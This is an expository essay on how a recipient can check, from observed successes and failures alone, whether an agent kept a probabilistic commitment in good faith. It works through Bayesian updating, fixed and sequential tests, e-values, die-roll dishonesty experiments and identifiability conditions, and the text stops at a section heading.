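# Verifying good faith in keeping a commitment when only the outcomes can be observed

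## The question, and the definition of good faith behind it

In research on systems of several agents, human or artificial, a commitment is one agent's promise to another about what its future actions will bring about, which lets the other agent plan ahead. The promised result often depends partly on chance, so an agent can do everything it promised and still fail, or neglect its promise and succeed. Verifying good faith means finding out whether the agent acted as it promised, which is hardest when only the outcomes can be observed.

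Durfee and Singh (2016), in *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments*, introduce the problem with the example of a physician. A physician who takes on a patient commits, perhaps without saying so, to improving the patient's condition. The treatment may then fail, or the physician may break it off to deal with a more serious condition. Durfee and Singh hold that a physician who followed proper standards of care has kept the commitment even if the patient does not recover, and most people would probably agree. But careless treatment could have left the patient in the same state, and the patient may be unable to tell whether the physician was careful.

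### Provider, recipient, policy and outcome

The *provider* is the agent that makes the commitment and the decisions behind it, and the *recipient* is the party that relies on it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023) use these names in *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments*, and give a car's turn signal as an everyday commitment. Drivers who meet at an intersection do not know each other's destinations or levels of patience, but the signal shows which road the car will take, and that is what they need to know. The *outcome* is what the recipient observes. In the simplest case, it is success if the promised condition holds at the deadline and failure if it does not. The *policy* is the provider's full rule for what it will do in every situation it may reach.

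*Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) gives an example in which a robot and a person work in separate regions. The robot can flick a switch that opens a gate on the person's side, which gives the person a shorter path to a goal. The switch works with probability 0.7 on each try, and a crowd may gather where the robot stands, which would give the robot a reason not to stay and try again. The person has to decide whether to wait for the gate or take a longer route, and the state of the gate is the only thing they both track. Because the switch is unreliable, the robot can promise only to open the gate by a certain time with a certain probability.

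The standard mathematical description of such a situation is a Markov decision process. It lists the states the world can be in and the actions open to the agent. For each state and action, it gives the probabilities of the possible next states and the reward the agent collects. Time runs in steps up to a fixed horizon. A policy assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state or to every history of states, actions and rewards. "Stay at the switch for up to three tries, then leave" is a policy, and "leave after two tries" is another. Durfee and Singh distinguish a policy from a plan, which usually describes one expected course of events. Events cannot upset a policy the way they can upset a plan, because a policy already contains an instruction for whatever happens.

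Given the process and a policy, we can calculate the probability of success. If the robot's tries are independent, one try opens the gate with probability 0.7, two tries with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and three with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. A robot that has promised to succeed with probability 0.95 must therefore be ready to make a third try.

### A promise about the policy

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty*, write a *probabilistic commitment* as a triple (Φ, T, ρ). Φ is the set of states that the provider promises to reach, for instance all the states in which the gate is open. T is the time at which the world should be in one of those states, and ρ is the promised probability. The provider keeps the commitment if it follows a policy π for which

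Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | s₀, π) ≥ ρ.

Here s₀ is the state of the world when the provider makes the promise, and S_T is the state at time T, which is still uncertain at that moment. The condition requires that, judged from the start, the policy leads to a promised state at the deadline with probability at least ρ. The definition also covers a provider that does not know exactly which Markov decision process it is in, provided there are a finite number of candidates and a known prior, meaning a probability for each candidate before the provider has learned anything. The probability in the condition is then an average over the candidates as well as over the randomness within each one.

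Under this definition, a provider acts in *good faith*, whatever the outcome, if it follows a policy that meets the condition. *Shirking* means following a policy that falls short of ρ because doing so suits the provider better. The definition differs from the ordinary idea of trying hard in several ways, all of which matter when checking for good faith.

The condition sets a threshold and does not require the provider's best effort. Durfee and Singh explain that a provider that promised success with probability 0.9 needs a policy that succeeds at least nine times in ten, while one that promised 0.1 may follow a policy that succeeds only one time in ten. If several policies meet the threshold, the provider may choose whichever it likes best. Durfee and Singh allow this freedom deliberately, so that an agent can pursue its own objectives while others depend on it. If no policy meets the threshold,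 the commitment is infeasible and the provider should not make it.

The moment of judgment matters too. Suppose the robot has promised 0.95, has time for three tries, and fails twice. With one try left, the chance that the gate will open is down to 0.7. The robot has still broken nothing, because its policy had a 0.973 chance of success when it gave its word. (The provider may also change its policy on the way, within limits that need some care.)

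A provider can also drop the task on purpose and remain in good faith. The shortfall 1 − ρ covers bad luck and, as Zhang and colleagues note, the chance that a better option appears. If a provider's method works 99 percent of the time it is used, the provider can set the job aside in 4 percent of cases, when something more urgent comes up, and still succeed with probability 0.99 × 0.96 = 0.9504, which is enough for a promise of 0.95. The physician who turns to a more serious condition may be in this position. So even a recipient who learned that the provider had abandoned the task once could not conclude from that alone that it had shirked. The recipient would also need to know how often the provider's policy calls for abandoning the task.

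The condition does not depend on motive. Durfee and Singh separate an agent's reasons for taking on a commitment from what the commitment requires. A purely selfish provider acts in good faith if its favourite policy happens to meet the threshold. "Good faith" is therefore narrower here than in law or everyday morals, where it usually involves honesty of purpose. The narrower meaning makes verification easier because nobody has to establish what the provider wanted.

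The definition's main attraction is that it puts keeping the promise wholly under the provider's control. A provider can't control whether a switch works or a patient responds to a drug, but it can control which policy it follows, and by following a suitable one it keeps its promise whatever happens. A standard based on outcomes would condemn some providers for failures they could not have prevented and credit others with results they did little to bring about.

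The definition also creates the verification problem, because whether a promise was kept depends on the provider's policy, which the recipient usually cannot see, rather than on the state of the world, which it often can. Anyone who had the policy and an accurate model of the environment could check the condition by calculating a probability, as with the gate, but the recipient lacks this information. Watching the provider at work would supply only part of it. If the gate opens at the first try, a robot that would have left after two tries behaves exactly like one that would have stayed for a third, though only the one that would have stayed was keeping a promise of 0.95.

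### Two other readings of a promise

Much of the research on commitments between agents treats them as promises of the result itself. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* gives the usual form, in which a debtor commits to a creditor to bring about a stated consequent if a stated antecedent holds. For example, a merchant commits to deliver the goods if the customer pays. If both payment and delivery are observable, the creditor can tell whether the debtor has kept the commitment without knowing how the debtor makes decisions. That is an advantage in open environments, where agents meet others of unknown design. *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, from 1999, develops a way to test compliance in that setting.

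When the result depends partly on chance, a provider that cannot guarantee it must either refuse to promise or attach conditions, and the list of conditions soon grows long. Zhang and colleagues mention a factory whose delivery depends on its suppliers meeting deadlines, its workers not striking and its shippers fulfilling their orders. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong, and a recipient would often be unable to check the items on the list. Conditions can also make a promise meaningless, as when an agent commits to something provided that nothing better comes along. One remedy is a penalty for backing out, but the recipient still does not know how likely the provider is to back out. Another is to replace the whole list of conditions with a single number, the probability ρ that they all hold.

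The recipient can use the stated probability to judge how far to rely on the promise, which it could not do with a list of permitted excuses. But an excuse from the list is easier to check. Others can investigate a factory's claim that a strike stopped it, whereas a factory that promised to keep its commitment with probability 0.95 and failed can say that this was one of the five cases in a hundred in which it expected to fail.

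Earlier work with probabilities took a second view and treated ρ as a prediction. The provider chooses a policy for its own reasons, works out what the policy implies for the recipient, and tells the recipient the resulting probability. In one research programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, the provider sent an updated probability when circumstances changed, and the recipient revised its plans in response. Such messages are useful, but they don't commit the provider to anything. If it finds something better to do, it changes its policy, and the old probability is out of date. Zhang and colleagues' definition reverses this dependence by requiring the provider's policy to fit the probability it promised.

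The idea of judging a commitment by conduct predates the Michigan group's version. Müller (2006), in *A Question of Trust*, proposed assessing commitments in terms of strategies, using a branching-time logic of agents and their choices. Commitments and strategies both vary in stringency, and an agent lives up to a commitment if its strategy is at least as stringent as the commitment requires. Müller (2008), in *Living up to one's commitments*, argued that trust depends mainly on whether agents live up to their commitments in this sense, and less on whether they fulfil them. *Promises Kept, Promises Broken* instead measures how well an agent has met its past commitments.

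Müller's proposal has the same gap as the later definition. It defines an agent's overall trustworthiness as an average over assessments of single cases, but a recipient who sees only results cannot make those assessments, because each one requires knowing the agent's strategy.

### The open question

The probabilistic definition did not need to close this gap because it was developed for providers assumed to be acting in good faith. Durfee and Singh consider agents that have an incentive to be trustworthy and will do all they can to deserve trust. In the 2020 article, Zhang and colleagues assume that agents are cooperative, so incentives are not at issue. Their example is a surgeon who wants the same thing as the patient but may find during the operation that the planned procedure will not work. They set out to determine how a willing agent should act when its circumstances are uncertain.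 The good faith of such providers does not need to be verified, because every failure is either bad luck or a permitted change of priorities.

The question arises when that assumption is dropped. Both papers raise it in their conclusions and place it in open systems, where agents have to earn trust. The 2016 paper asks "how easy it would be to know whether to bestow trust on an agent" when the recipient can observe the outcomes but neither the decisions nor the processes that led to them. The 2020 paper asks how easy it would be to verify that an agent has acted in good faith, "where the outcomes of the decisions are observable but the decisions themselves are not". The first question is about whether to rely on an agent in future, while the second is about what an agent has already done. A recipient might get a usable answer to the first without settling the second, for instance by making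 sure the agent gains nothing by shirking. The 2016 paper points to two possible aids, review by an independent expert and certification of an agent's decision process, both of which look at something other than outcomes.

Durfee and Singh also assume that the provider has an accurate model of its environment, and they set aside agents that promise something they are incapable of doing. Without that assumption, a failure could be due to bad luck, to shirking, or to a provider that meant to keep its word but misjudged its chances. A recipient who sees only outcomes cannot distinguish an overconfident provider whose policy succeeds 80 percent of the time from a shirking one with the same success rate. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with a form of this problem in artificial agents that make promises to users, such as an agent that says "A colleague will call you back" but has no power to make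 a colleague do anything. Someone who knows what the agent is able to do can tell, without waiting for the outcome, whether it could keep that promise.

No later work appears to have taken up the verification question by name. The 2020 article lists it among four directions for future work, and the same researchers later pursued two of the other three. One was which commitment cooperating agents should choose, the subject of *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (2020). The other was how the recipient of a commitment should plan around it. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that a recipient can limit its losses from planning on incomplete information when the provider has promised to bring a condition about. For a promise to keep an existing condition in place, they found no strategy that does so. Their closing list of future work does not mention verifying good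 faith, but an abstract that the University of South Carolina posted for a talk by Zhang, then a final-year doctoral student, lists "verification of trustworthy multiagency" as a future topic.

Zhang and colleagues report that Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi devised a closely related method in 2017 for inferring that an agent has abandoned a commitment. It checks whether the agent's current actions fit any known plan for fulfilling the commitment. The method requires observing those actions. It also assumes that a committed agent pursues its commitment single-mindedly, which the probabilistic definition does not require.

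*Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (2023) is closer in form. Its players each set some true-or-false variables, and a principal, the party with a stake in the result, sees only a subset of them, so several combinations of choices can produce the same observation. The paper's "verification problem" is whether the principal can tell, from what it sees, that the players' equilibrium behaviour meets its goal. A provider's policy is what economists call a *hidden action*, a choice that the other party cannot observe. They call the resulting temptation moral hazard. The commitment problem adds chance, so even a single policy can produce different observations.

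A third related paper, *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026), examines whether a test can identify the better-informed decision maker from only the results of decisions actually taken. Such a test exists when the agents decide simultaneously, but it gives the decision maker a reason to choose badly, possibly no better than at random. When the agents decide in sequence, no such test exists. The task would be trivial if the tester knew what information the agents had, because the tester could then compare the results with the best that this information allows. The recipient of a probabilistic commitment doesn't need to work out a benchmark for the provider's performance, because the provider has stated one, ρ, in advance.

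### A running example

Durfee and Singh describe an artificial agent that can offer a human operator either of two commitments: an analysis within two minutes with probability at least 0.95, or within one minute with probability 0.5. The second probability is lower because the agent's faster tool works in fewer cases. With the first commitment, the operator prepares to use the analysis when it arrives, but with the second she starts doing the analysis herself as a backup, a plan that is worth less to her.

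For the first promise, suppose the provider can choose between two policies. One runs the thorough tool and delivers the analysis in time with probability exactly 0.95. The other spends part of the two minutes on work the provider cares about more, and delivers in time with probability 0.80. The 0.95 comes from Durfee and Singh, and the 0.80 is illustrative. The operator sees only whether the analysis is there after two minutes.

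| Provider's policy | Analysis arrives in time | Analysis does not arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Shirking | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Shirking harms the operator. She has no backup because she planned for a failure in one case out of twenty, but the true rate is one in five. The second policy is shirking because of the promise that preceded it. If the provider had promised 0.80, the same conduct would have been in good faith, and the operator could have decided whether she needed a backup.

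If the two minutes pass without an analysis and the operator concludes that the provider shirked, she may be making a *false accusation*, which means judging that a provider shirked when it acted in good faith but was unlucky. If the analysis arrives and she concludes that all is well, she may be making the error of *missed shirking*, which means clearing a provider that shirked but was lucky. An operator who treats every failure as proof of shirking will wrongly accuse a good-faith provider 5 percent of the time, which may be tolerable. But on any one occasion she will clear a shirking provider 80 percent of the time, because its analysis arrives that often. If she never accuses anyone, she makes no false accusations but catches no shirking. A single outcome can take only two values, so unless she decides partly at random, her only other options are to accuse every provider or to accuse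 only those that deliver.

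## What a record of successes and failures can show

A recipient who relies on the same provider repeatedly can judge it on its whole record instead of a single outcome. The calculations here assume favourable conditions: the recipient knows ρ, the tasks are alike, luck on one task is independent of luck on the next, and the provider follows the same policy every time, whether or not anyone is testing it. Real tasks often differ in difficulty, and a provider that knows how it is being tested can adapt, so recipients will seldom do as well as these calculations suggest.

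### What one failure is worth

In the running example, where the promise is 0.95, a good-faith provider fails in 5 percent of cases and a shirking provider fails in 20 percent. A failure is therefore 0.20/0.05 = 4 times as probable under shirking as under good faith, and this number is the *likelihood ratio* of the failure.

If shirking is rare enough, a provider that fails probably acted in good faith, even when the likelihood ratio is 4. Suppose the operator thinks that one provider in ten shirks. Of 1,000 providers, 100 shirk and 20 of those fail, while 900 act in good faith and 45 of those fail. Shirking providers account for 20 of the 65 failures, or about 31 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer by multiplying the odds of shirking before the observation, 1 to 9, by the likelihood ratio. The odds after it are 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13.

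If the next task fails too, the operator multiplies by 4 again. The odds of shirking become 16 to 9, a probability of 64 percent. A third failure raises it to 88 percent. She can multiply this way only because the tasks are independent. If a single network fault had stopped both analyses, she would have learned almost nothing from the second failure.

Each success is weak evidence of the provider's good faith, because a shirking provider also succeeds most of the time. The likelihood ratio of a success is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. It takes about eight successes to offset one failure.

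With so little evidence, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting suspicion. After two failures, an operator whose suspicion started at 1 percent is only at 14 percent, while one who started at 50 percent is at 94 percent. They could reasonably disagree about whether to keep using the provider, and only a much longer record would bring them to agree.

### Testing on a fixed number of tasks

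An operator who cannot justify a particular starting suspicion can use a test that limits the two errors directly. In the simplest version, she decides beforehand how many tasks to count and how many failures to allow, and she accuses the provider if it exceeds that allowance. The hypothesis of good faith is that the success rate is at least 0.95. Among providers that meet this standard, one at exactly 0.95 is the most likely to be falsely accused, so an allowance that limits the risk for that provider also limits it for the others. The operator must also choose a lower rate to detect, 0.80 in this example, because no test of reasonable length can catch a provider whose rate is 0.9499.

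Suppose she accepts a 5 percent chance of a false accusation and wants to catch a shirking provider 90 percent of the time, which leaves a 10 percent chance of missed shirking. The usual approximation treats the number of failures as if it followed the bell-shaped normal distribution. The number of tasks she needs is then

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 1.282 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) / (0.95 − 0.80)]² ≈ 34.

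The two square roots measure how much a single outcome varies under each policy. The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the distances from the average, in standard deviations, that leave 5 percent and 10 percent of a normal distribution in one tail.

With so few failures, the approximation slightly underestimates how many tasks the operator needs, because her allowance must be a whole number of failures. If she counts 34 tasks and accuses at four failures, the exact binomial probability of a false accusation is 8.8 percent, which is too high. If she waits for a fifth failure, it drops to 2.6 percent, but she then catches only 84 percent of shirking providers. The shortest test that meets both of her limits uses 38 tasks and accuses at five failures, with a 4.0 percent chance of a false accusation and a 90.1 percent chance of detecting shirking.

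The operator has a 4 percent chance of accusing a good-faith provider, but the share of her accusations that are false can be much higher. If one provider in ten shirks, then out of every 1,000 providers she will accuse about 90 of the 100 that shirk and about 36 of the 900 that act in good faith, so more than a quarter of those she accuses will have kept their word. The 90 percent detection rate applies only to providers that shirk as much as she assumed. A provider whose policy succeeds 90 percent of the time is also breaking its promise, but the test would catch it only a third of the time.

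### Small shortfalls need long records

The number of tasks rises steeply as the shortfall shrinks. For the same two error limits, the normal approximation gives:

| Success rate to detect, against a promise of 0.95 | Shortfall | Tasks needed, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 34 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 220 |
| 0.94 | 0.01 | 4,400 |
| 0.945 | 0.005 | 17,000 |

For 0.94, an exact calculation adds only about 1 percent to the total.

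The reason is that the evidence of shirking and the noise of luck grow at different speeds. Over n tasks, a provider with a shortfall of d produces n × d more failures than it should, on average. Luck also moves the number of failures up and down, but good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the typical size of this movement grows only with √n. For the extra failures to stand out, n × d must be several times √n, which means that n must be proportional to 1/d². Halving the shortfall therefore roughly quadruples the number of tasks. (The table doesn't follow this rule exactly for the larger shortfalls, because outcomes also vary more at a success rate of 0.80 than at 0.94.)

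A provider that delivers one analysis every working day would take about seven weeks to complete 34 tasks and about 17 years to complete 4,400. A recipient can therefore expect to detect gross neglect from outcomes, but in most ordinary dealings it won't detect a provider that lets its success rate fall one percentage point below what it promised.

### Wald's sequential test

Counting a fixed number of tasks wastes effort when the answer is clear early on. If the first six analyses all fail to arrive, nobody needs to wait for the thirty-eighth. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) sets out a method for using the results so far to decide when to stop. According to Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the method grew out of a problem that Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered as wartime analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group.

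The method is called the sequential probability ratio test. The operator keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1. After each task she multiplies it by 4 if the provider failed and by 0.84 if it succeeded. She accuses the provider if the ratio reaches an upper limit, clears it if the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise waits for the next task. She calculates Wald's limits from the error rates she will accept. The upper limit is the detection rate divided by the false accusation rate, 0.90/0.05 = 18. The lower limit is the rate of missed shirking divided by the rate at which she clears good-faith providers, 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.

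Here is how the test runs on a short record with three failures:

| Task | Outcome | Running likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.84 | Continue |
| 2 | Success | 0.71 | Continue |
| 3 | Failure | 2.8 | Continue |
| 4 | Success | 2.4 | Continue |
| 5 | Failure | 9.6 | Continue |
| 6 | Success | 8.0 | Continue |
| 7 | Failure | 32 | Accuse |

Two failures at the start would bring the ratio to 16, just short of the limit, so accusing the provider takes at least three tasks. Clearing the provider takes at least 14 tasks, all of them successes.

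According to Wald's approximate formulas, the test takes an average of about 17 tasks when the provider is shirking and 21 when it is acting in good faith. The true averages are somewhat higher, because the formulas leave out how far a failure can carry the ratio past the limit, but still well below the 38 tasks of the fixed test. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whether the provider is shirking or acting in good faith.

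That result holds for a choice between exactly two success rates, here 0.95 and 0.80. If a provider's real rate is about 0.89, failures raise the ratio about as fast as successes lower it, so the test can run for a long time and may end either way. The saving is also only an average, and the ratio may still be between the limits on the date when a recipient has to decide.

### Why repeated looks lead to false accusations

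Wald's limits allow for a decision after every task, but the limits of a fixed test do not. Even so, people often look at a record as it grows and stop when they see something striking. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, a 2026 paper, describes a typical case in which researchers get an inconclusive result from 100 participants, add more participants, and test again, this time with a positive result. The second test is invalid because a fixed test keeps its stated error rate only if the researchers set the sample size in advance.

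Suppose the operator in the running example checks after every task whether the failures so far would be surprising at the 5 percent level, as if she had planned to stop at that point, and accuses the provider the first time they are. One failure on the first task is enough, since it has a probability of exactly 5 percent, as are two failures in the first seven tasks or three in the first sixteen. Over 40 tasks she will falsely accuse a good-faith provider about 14 percent of the time, although each check on its own has an error rate of no more than 5 percent. The overall rate is higher because each check is another chance to mistake bad luck for shirking, and because she stops at the first alarm, later successes can't count in the provider's favor. If she kept checking forever, she would eventually accuse every provider whose success rate was exactly 0.95.

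In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) found the same kind of error in simulated drug trials. When the data were checked 20 times without correction, between 13 and 15 percent of trials of a useless treatment ended in a false positive, compared with an intended rate of 2.5 percent. A Bayesian rule that stopped a trial once the probability that the treatment was superior passed 97.5 percent did no better than repeated significance tests. Its threshold had to rise to about 99.8 percent to bring the error back to the intended rate. An operator who updates her suspicion by Bayes' rule after every task, and accuses the provider when it passes a fixed threshold, should therefore not assume that the threshold also limits her rate of false accusations.

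### Betting against the provider

One remedy is to plan the looks in advance and make each one stricter. Another is an *anytime-valid* test, which remains valid however often the recipient looks and whenever she chooses to stop. Many of these tests use *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, which here means that the provider is acting in good faith.

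The operator can produce e-values by placing imaginary bets. She starts with a stake of 1 and bets before each task that the provider will fail. Let each failure multiply her stake by 4 and each success multiply it by 0.842, the same factors as in Wald's test. If the provider succeeds exactly 95 percent of the time, the average factor is

0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1,

so the game is fair and she should not expect to gain. Against a provider that does better than it promised, she loses on average. Against the shirking provider the average factor is 0.20 × 4 + 0.80 × 0.842 = 1.47, and her stake tends to grow. A large stake is therefore evidence of shirking.

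She accuses the provider once her stake reaches 20. The chance that this ever happens to a good-faith provider is at most 1 in 20, however long the record becomes. If she stopped playing as soon as she had 20, and got there more than one time in 20, her average final stake would be more than the 1 she started with. That is impossible because no stopping rule can produce an average gain from a fair game when the player cannot go into debt. Sokolova and Sokolov trace this bound, now called Ville's inequality, to work that Ville published in 1939. To keep the false accusation rate to at most α, she has to wait until the stake reaches 1/α.

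With these factors, the operator can apply the rule by counting failures. She accuses the provider if its third failure comes within the first 9 tasks, its fourth within 18, its fifth within 27, its sixth within 36, and so on. The record in the table above has its third failure at the seventh task, so this rule also leads to an accusation. The rule is very close to Wald's test without the lower limit, so the operator never formally clears a provider and can keep watching for as long as she likes.

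*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) describes how long such a test usually takes. When the bets follow the likelihood ratio, the time to an accusation is roughly log(1/α) divided by the average growth per task in the logarithm of the stake. For the shirking provider, this growth is 0.20 × ln 4 − 0.80 × ln(0.95/0.80), or about 0.14, and ln 20 is about 3, so an accusation takes around 21 tasks. For a provider that succeeds 94 percent of the time, even the best bets yield growth of only about 0.001 per task, so an accusation takes around 3,000 tasks. Checking continuously saves some time, but detecting a small shortfall still requires a long record.

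A test that lets the recipient check the record at any time can be less likely to detect shirking than a test done once at a fixed point. After 38 tasks, the counting rule has caught about 80 percent of shirking providers, compared with 90 percent for the fixed test of the same length. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulations with 20 planned looks, the betting test detected a real benefit in 72.3 percent of trials and a conventional design in 86.1 percent, although the order reversed when researchers monitored the data continuously. Clerico and colleagues proved that the best anytime-valid test for detecting a known alternative by a fixed deadline has exactly the same detection rate as the best fixed test, but it loses most of the chance of an early accusation. A recipient who knows that she will judge the provider only once, after 38 tasks, should use the fixed test.

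The choice of bets matters too. Any fair bet protects the good-faith provider, but *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) points out that this protection alone does not guarantee how fast evidence of shirking will build up. Bets designed to catch a success rate of 0.80 are too large for a provider whose real rate is 0.90. The provider's failures raise the operator's stake, but its successes lower the stake slightly faster, so she may never reach 20. She could place smaller bets aimed at 0.90, divide her stake among several possible rates, or adjust her bets as the record grows. All of these are valid if she fixes each bet before she sees the outcome.

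### Cheating that shows only in a group

A recipient who deals with many providers once each has no long record for any of them, but she can still compare the whole group's results with what good faith would produce. Economists and psychologists have measured dishonesty this way for years, in experiments where each participant rolls a die in private and has a reason to lie about the result.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, gave students in Zurich a die and asked them to report their first roll. A report of 1 to 5 earned that number of Swiss francs, and a report of 6 earned nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged the students to roll several more times to check that the die was fair, so that the number left showing would prove nothing. Nobody could find out what any one student had rolled. But the experimenters knew what honest reports would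 look like as a group, because each payoff should come up one time in six. In this design the fair die does the job that ρ does for a probabilistic commitment. (The students could misreport an outcome, whereas a provider's outcome is visible and its conduct is hidden, but the statistical reasoning is the same.)

Among 389 first-time participants, the reports were far from even:

| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
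|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Expected if all were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

About 136 people claimed the top payoff. Honest reporting would have produced about 65 such claims on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. Luck cannot plausibly explain the difference, so some participants must have lied.

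Yet nobody could prove that any one of them had lied. About one participant in six really did roll a 5. If all of those people reported it, they made up 16.7 of the 35.0 percent who claimed the top payoff, so someone who accused everyone who reported a 5 would be wrong nearly half the time. The case against any one person who reported a 4 was even weaker, though some of them had lied without claiming the maximum. The study's title refers to these liars, because a 4 looks less suspicious than a 5.

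The experimenters could estimate how many people had lied only by assuming that nobody lies in order to earn nothing, so that everyone who reported a payoff of zero was honest. Since an honest person rolls a 6 one time in six, the honest share of the group is about 6 × 6.4 = 39 percent. By a similar calculation, at most 22 percent would claim the maximum whatever they rolled. The 39 percent estimate rests on just the 25 people who reported zero, and sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 24 to 53 percent. The evidence that people cheated is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much they cheated.

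Later work on a far larger scale has the same limitation. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016) combined 90 studies of this type, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues could calculate this from the reports and the known odds alone, but they state that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell how many participants lied or by how much.

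Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies*, a meta-analysis of 565 experiments, estimated the share of liars at 52 percent for tasks with several possible outcomes, such as a die roll, and 30 percent for tasks with two, such as a coin flip. Joe, Leif and Uri (2023), in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the blog Data Colada, showed how unreliable such estimates can be. In one of the experiments, 60 students each flipped a coin four times and earned a euro for every tail they reported. About four of them should have flipped no tails, but nobody reported that result, so the meta-analysis counted all 60 as liars. Even if half of the students had been honest, there was about a one in seven chance that none of the honest ones would flip four heads. Gerlach and colleagues accepted that the estimate is unreliable when few people are likely to get the lowest outcome. After they corrected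 their data and left out the experiments with too few such people, they still found a gap between the two kinds of task, with estimates of 50 and 30 percent.

A recipient of commitments can reason in the same way. Suppose that 1,000 providers each promise a result with probability 0.95, and 80 of them fail. If all of them had acted in good faith, about 50 would have failed, and an excess this large would almost never happen by chance. If shirking providers succeed 80 percent of the time, about 200 of the 1,000 are shirking. They would produce about 40 of the failures, and the other 40 would come from providers that kept their word. The recipient can now replace her guess that one provider in ten shirks with an estimate of one in five. A single failure then raises the probability that a provider shirked to 50 percent, which is still not enough to conclude that it did. The total would also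 be about 80 if all 1,000 providers had a success rate of 0.92.

When the evidence concerns only the group, any response to it also falls on the whole group. In *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task*, the experimenters asked participants not to cheat, but the average reported roll was still above 3.5, the average for a fair die. Before the second round, they threatened to fine every participant if it happened again. They could carry out this threat without proving that any particular person had cheated, but honest participants would be fined too.

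Evidence against individuals starts to appear once each person has a record. Of 111 people who took part in Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's experiment twice, 23 claimed the top payoff both times, compared with about three expected if everyone had reported honestly. In *Beyond attention*, a drug study that used a similar task, each participant rolled a die 25 times in private, with an even chance of winning on each roll. An honest person would report 18 or more wins about 2 percent of the time, so such a report is suspicious, but an experimenter who accused everyone who made one would expect to accuse two of every 100 honest participants.

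## What no record of outcomes can show

A recipient with a long enough record can learn a provider's success rate as precisely as she likes. Suppose the operator in the running example knows the rate exactly. If she also knows how hard the tasks are, and the provider treats every task alike, she can check a promise of 0.95 by comparing it with that rate. Without those assumptions, a provider with a rate of 0.80 may not have shirked, while one with a rate of 0.95 may have broken its word on some of the tasks. Even if both assumptions hold, she learns little about what the provider did.

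### Different policies with the same outcomes

Two policies are *outcome-equivalent* if they give the observable outcomes exactly the same probabilities. For example, two providers can both succeed on 95 percent of their tasks. One runs a tool on every task, and the tool works 95 percent of the time. The other, described earlier, has a better tool that works 99 percent of the time but sets about 4 percent of its tasks aside for urgent jobs.

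| | Runs its tool on every task | Has a better tool, sets some tasks aside |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 100% | 95.96% |
| Success rate on attempted tasks | 95% | 99% |
| Failures through bad luck, as a share of all tasks | 5% | 0.96% |
| Failures on purpose, as a share of all tasks | 0% | 4.04% |
| Overall success rate | 95% | 95% |

The provider with the better tool chose about four-fifths of its failures, while the other provider's failures were all bad luck. But if urgent jobs turn up at random, every possible run of successes and failures is exactly as probable under one provider's policy as under the other's. The likelihood ratio stays at 1 however long the record becomes, so the operator can never learn from it which policy a provider is following.

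Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, worked out when outcomes reveal enough about hidden actions to support cooperation in repeated games. Their players cannot see one another's actions, only a public outcome that depends partly on chance. One of their conditions concerns a single player. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, restate it with a matrix Π that has one row for each action open to that player. Each row lists the probabilities of the possible outcomes if the player takes that action and everyone else behaves as expected. The condition is

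rank Π = |A|,

where |A| is the number of actions. It means that nobody could produce any row by combining the others. No action may therefore give the same outcome probabilities as another action, or as a random mixture of other actions.

The running example meets this condition as long as the provider has only two policies. Their rows are (0.95, 0.05) and (0.80, 0.20), and neither is a multiple of the other. The condition fails if the provider has a third policy of running the thorough tool with too little computing time, which succeeds 87.5 percent of the time. The row for this policy, (0.875, 0.125), is the average of the other two. The outcomes therefore have the same distribution whether the provider follows the third policy on every task or tosses a fair coin before each task to decide whether to shirk.

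The rank of the matrix can't exceed the number of different outcomes. If an operator sees only success or failure, the condition therefore can't hold for a provider with more than two policies, and most providers have far more. A provider that may face ten situations, with two possible actions in each, has 1,024 policies.

When two providers contribute to the same result, the operator may also want to know which of them is at fault. Suppose that one provider collects the data, another analyses it, and carelessness by either lowers the success rate from 0.95 to 0.80. From a rate of 0.80, the operator can infer that somebody was careless, but not who. The central condition in Fudenberg and colleagues rules out this ambiguity. For any two players, there must be some pattern of behaviour from which no departure by one gives the same outcome probabilities as a departure by the other. If each player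 has two actions, this requires at least three possible outcomes. For example, if carelessness by the first provider led to incomplete analyses and carelessness by the second led to none, the operator could tell which provider was at fault from how the work failed.

### Whether the difference matters to the recipient

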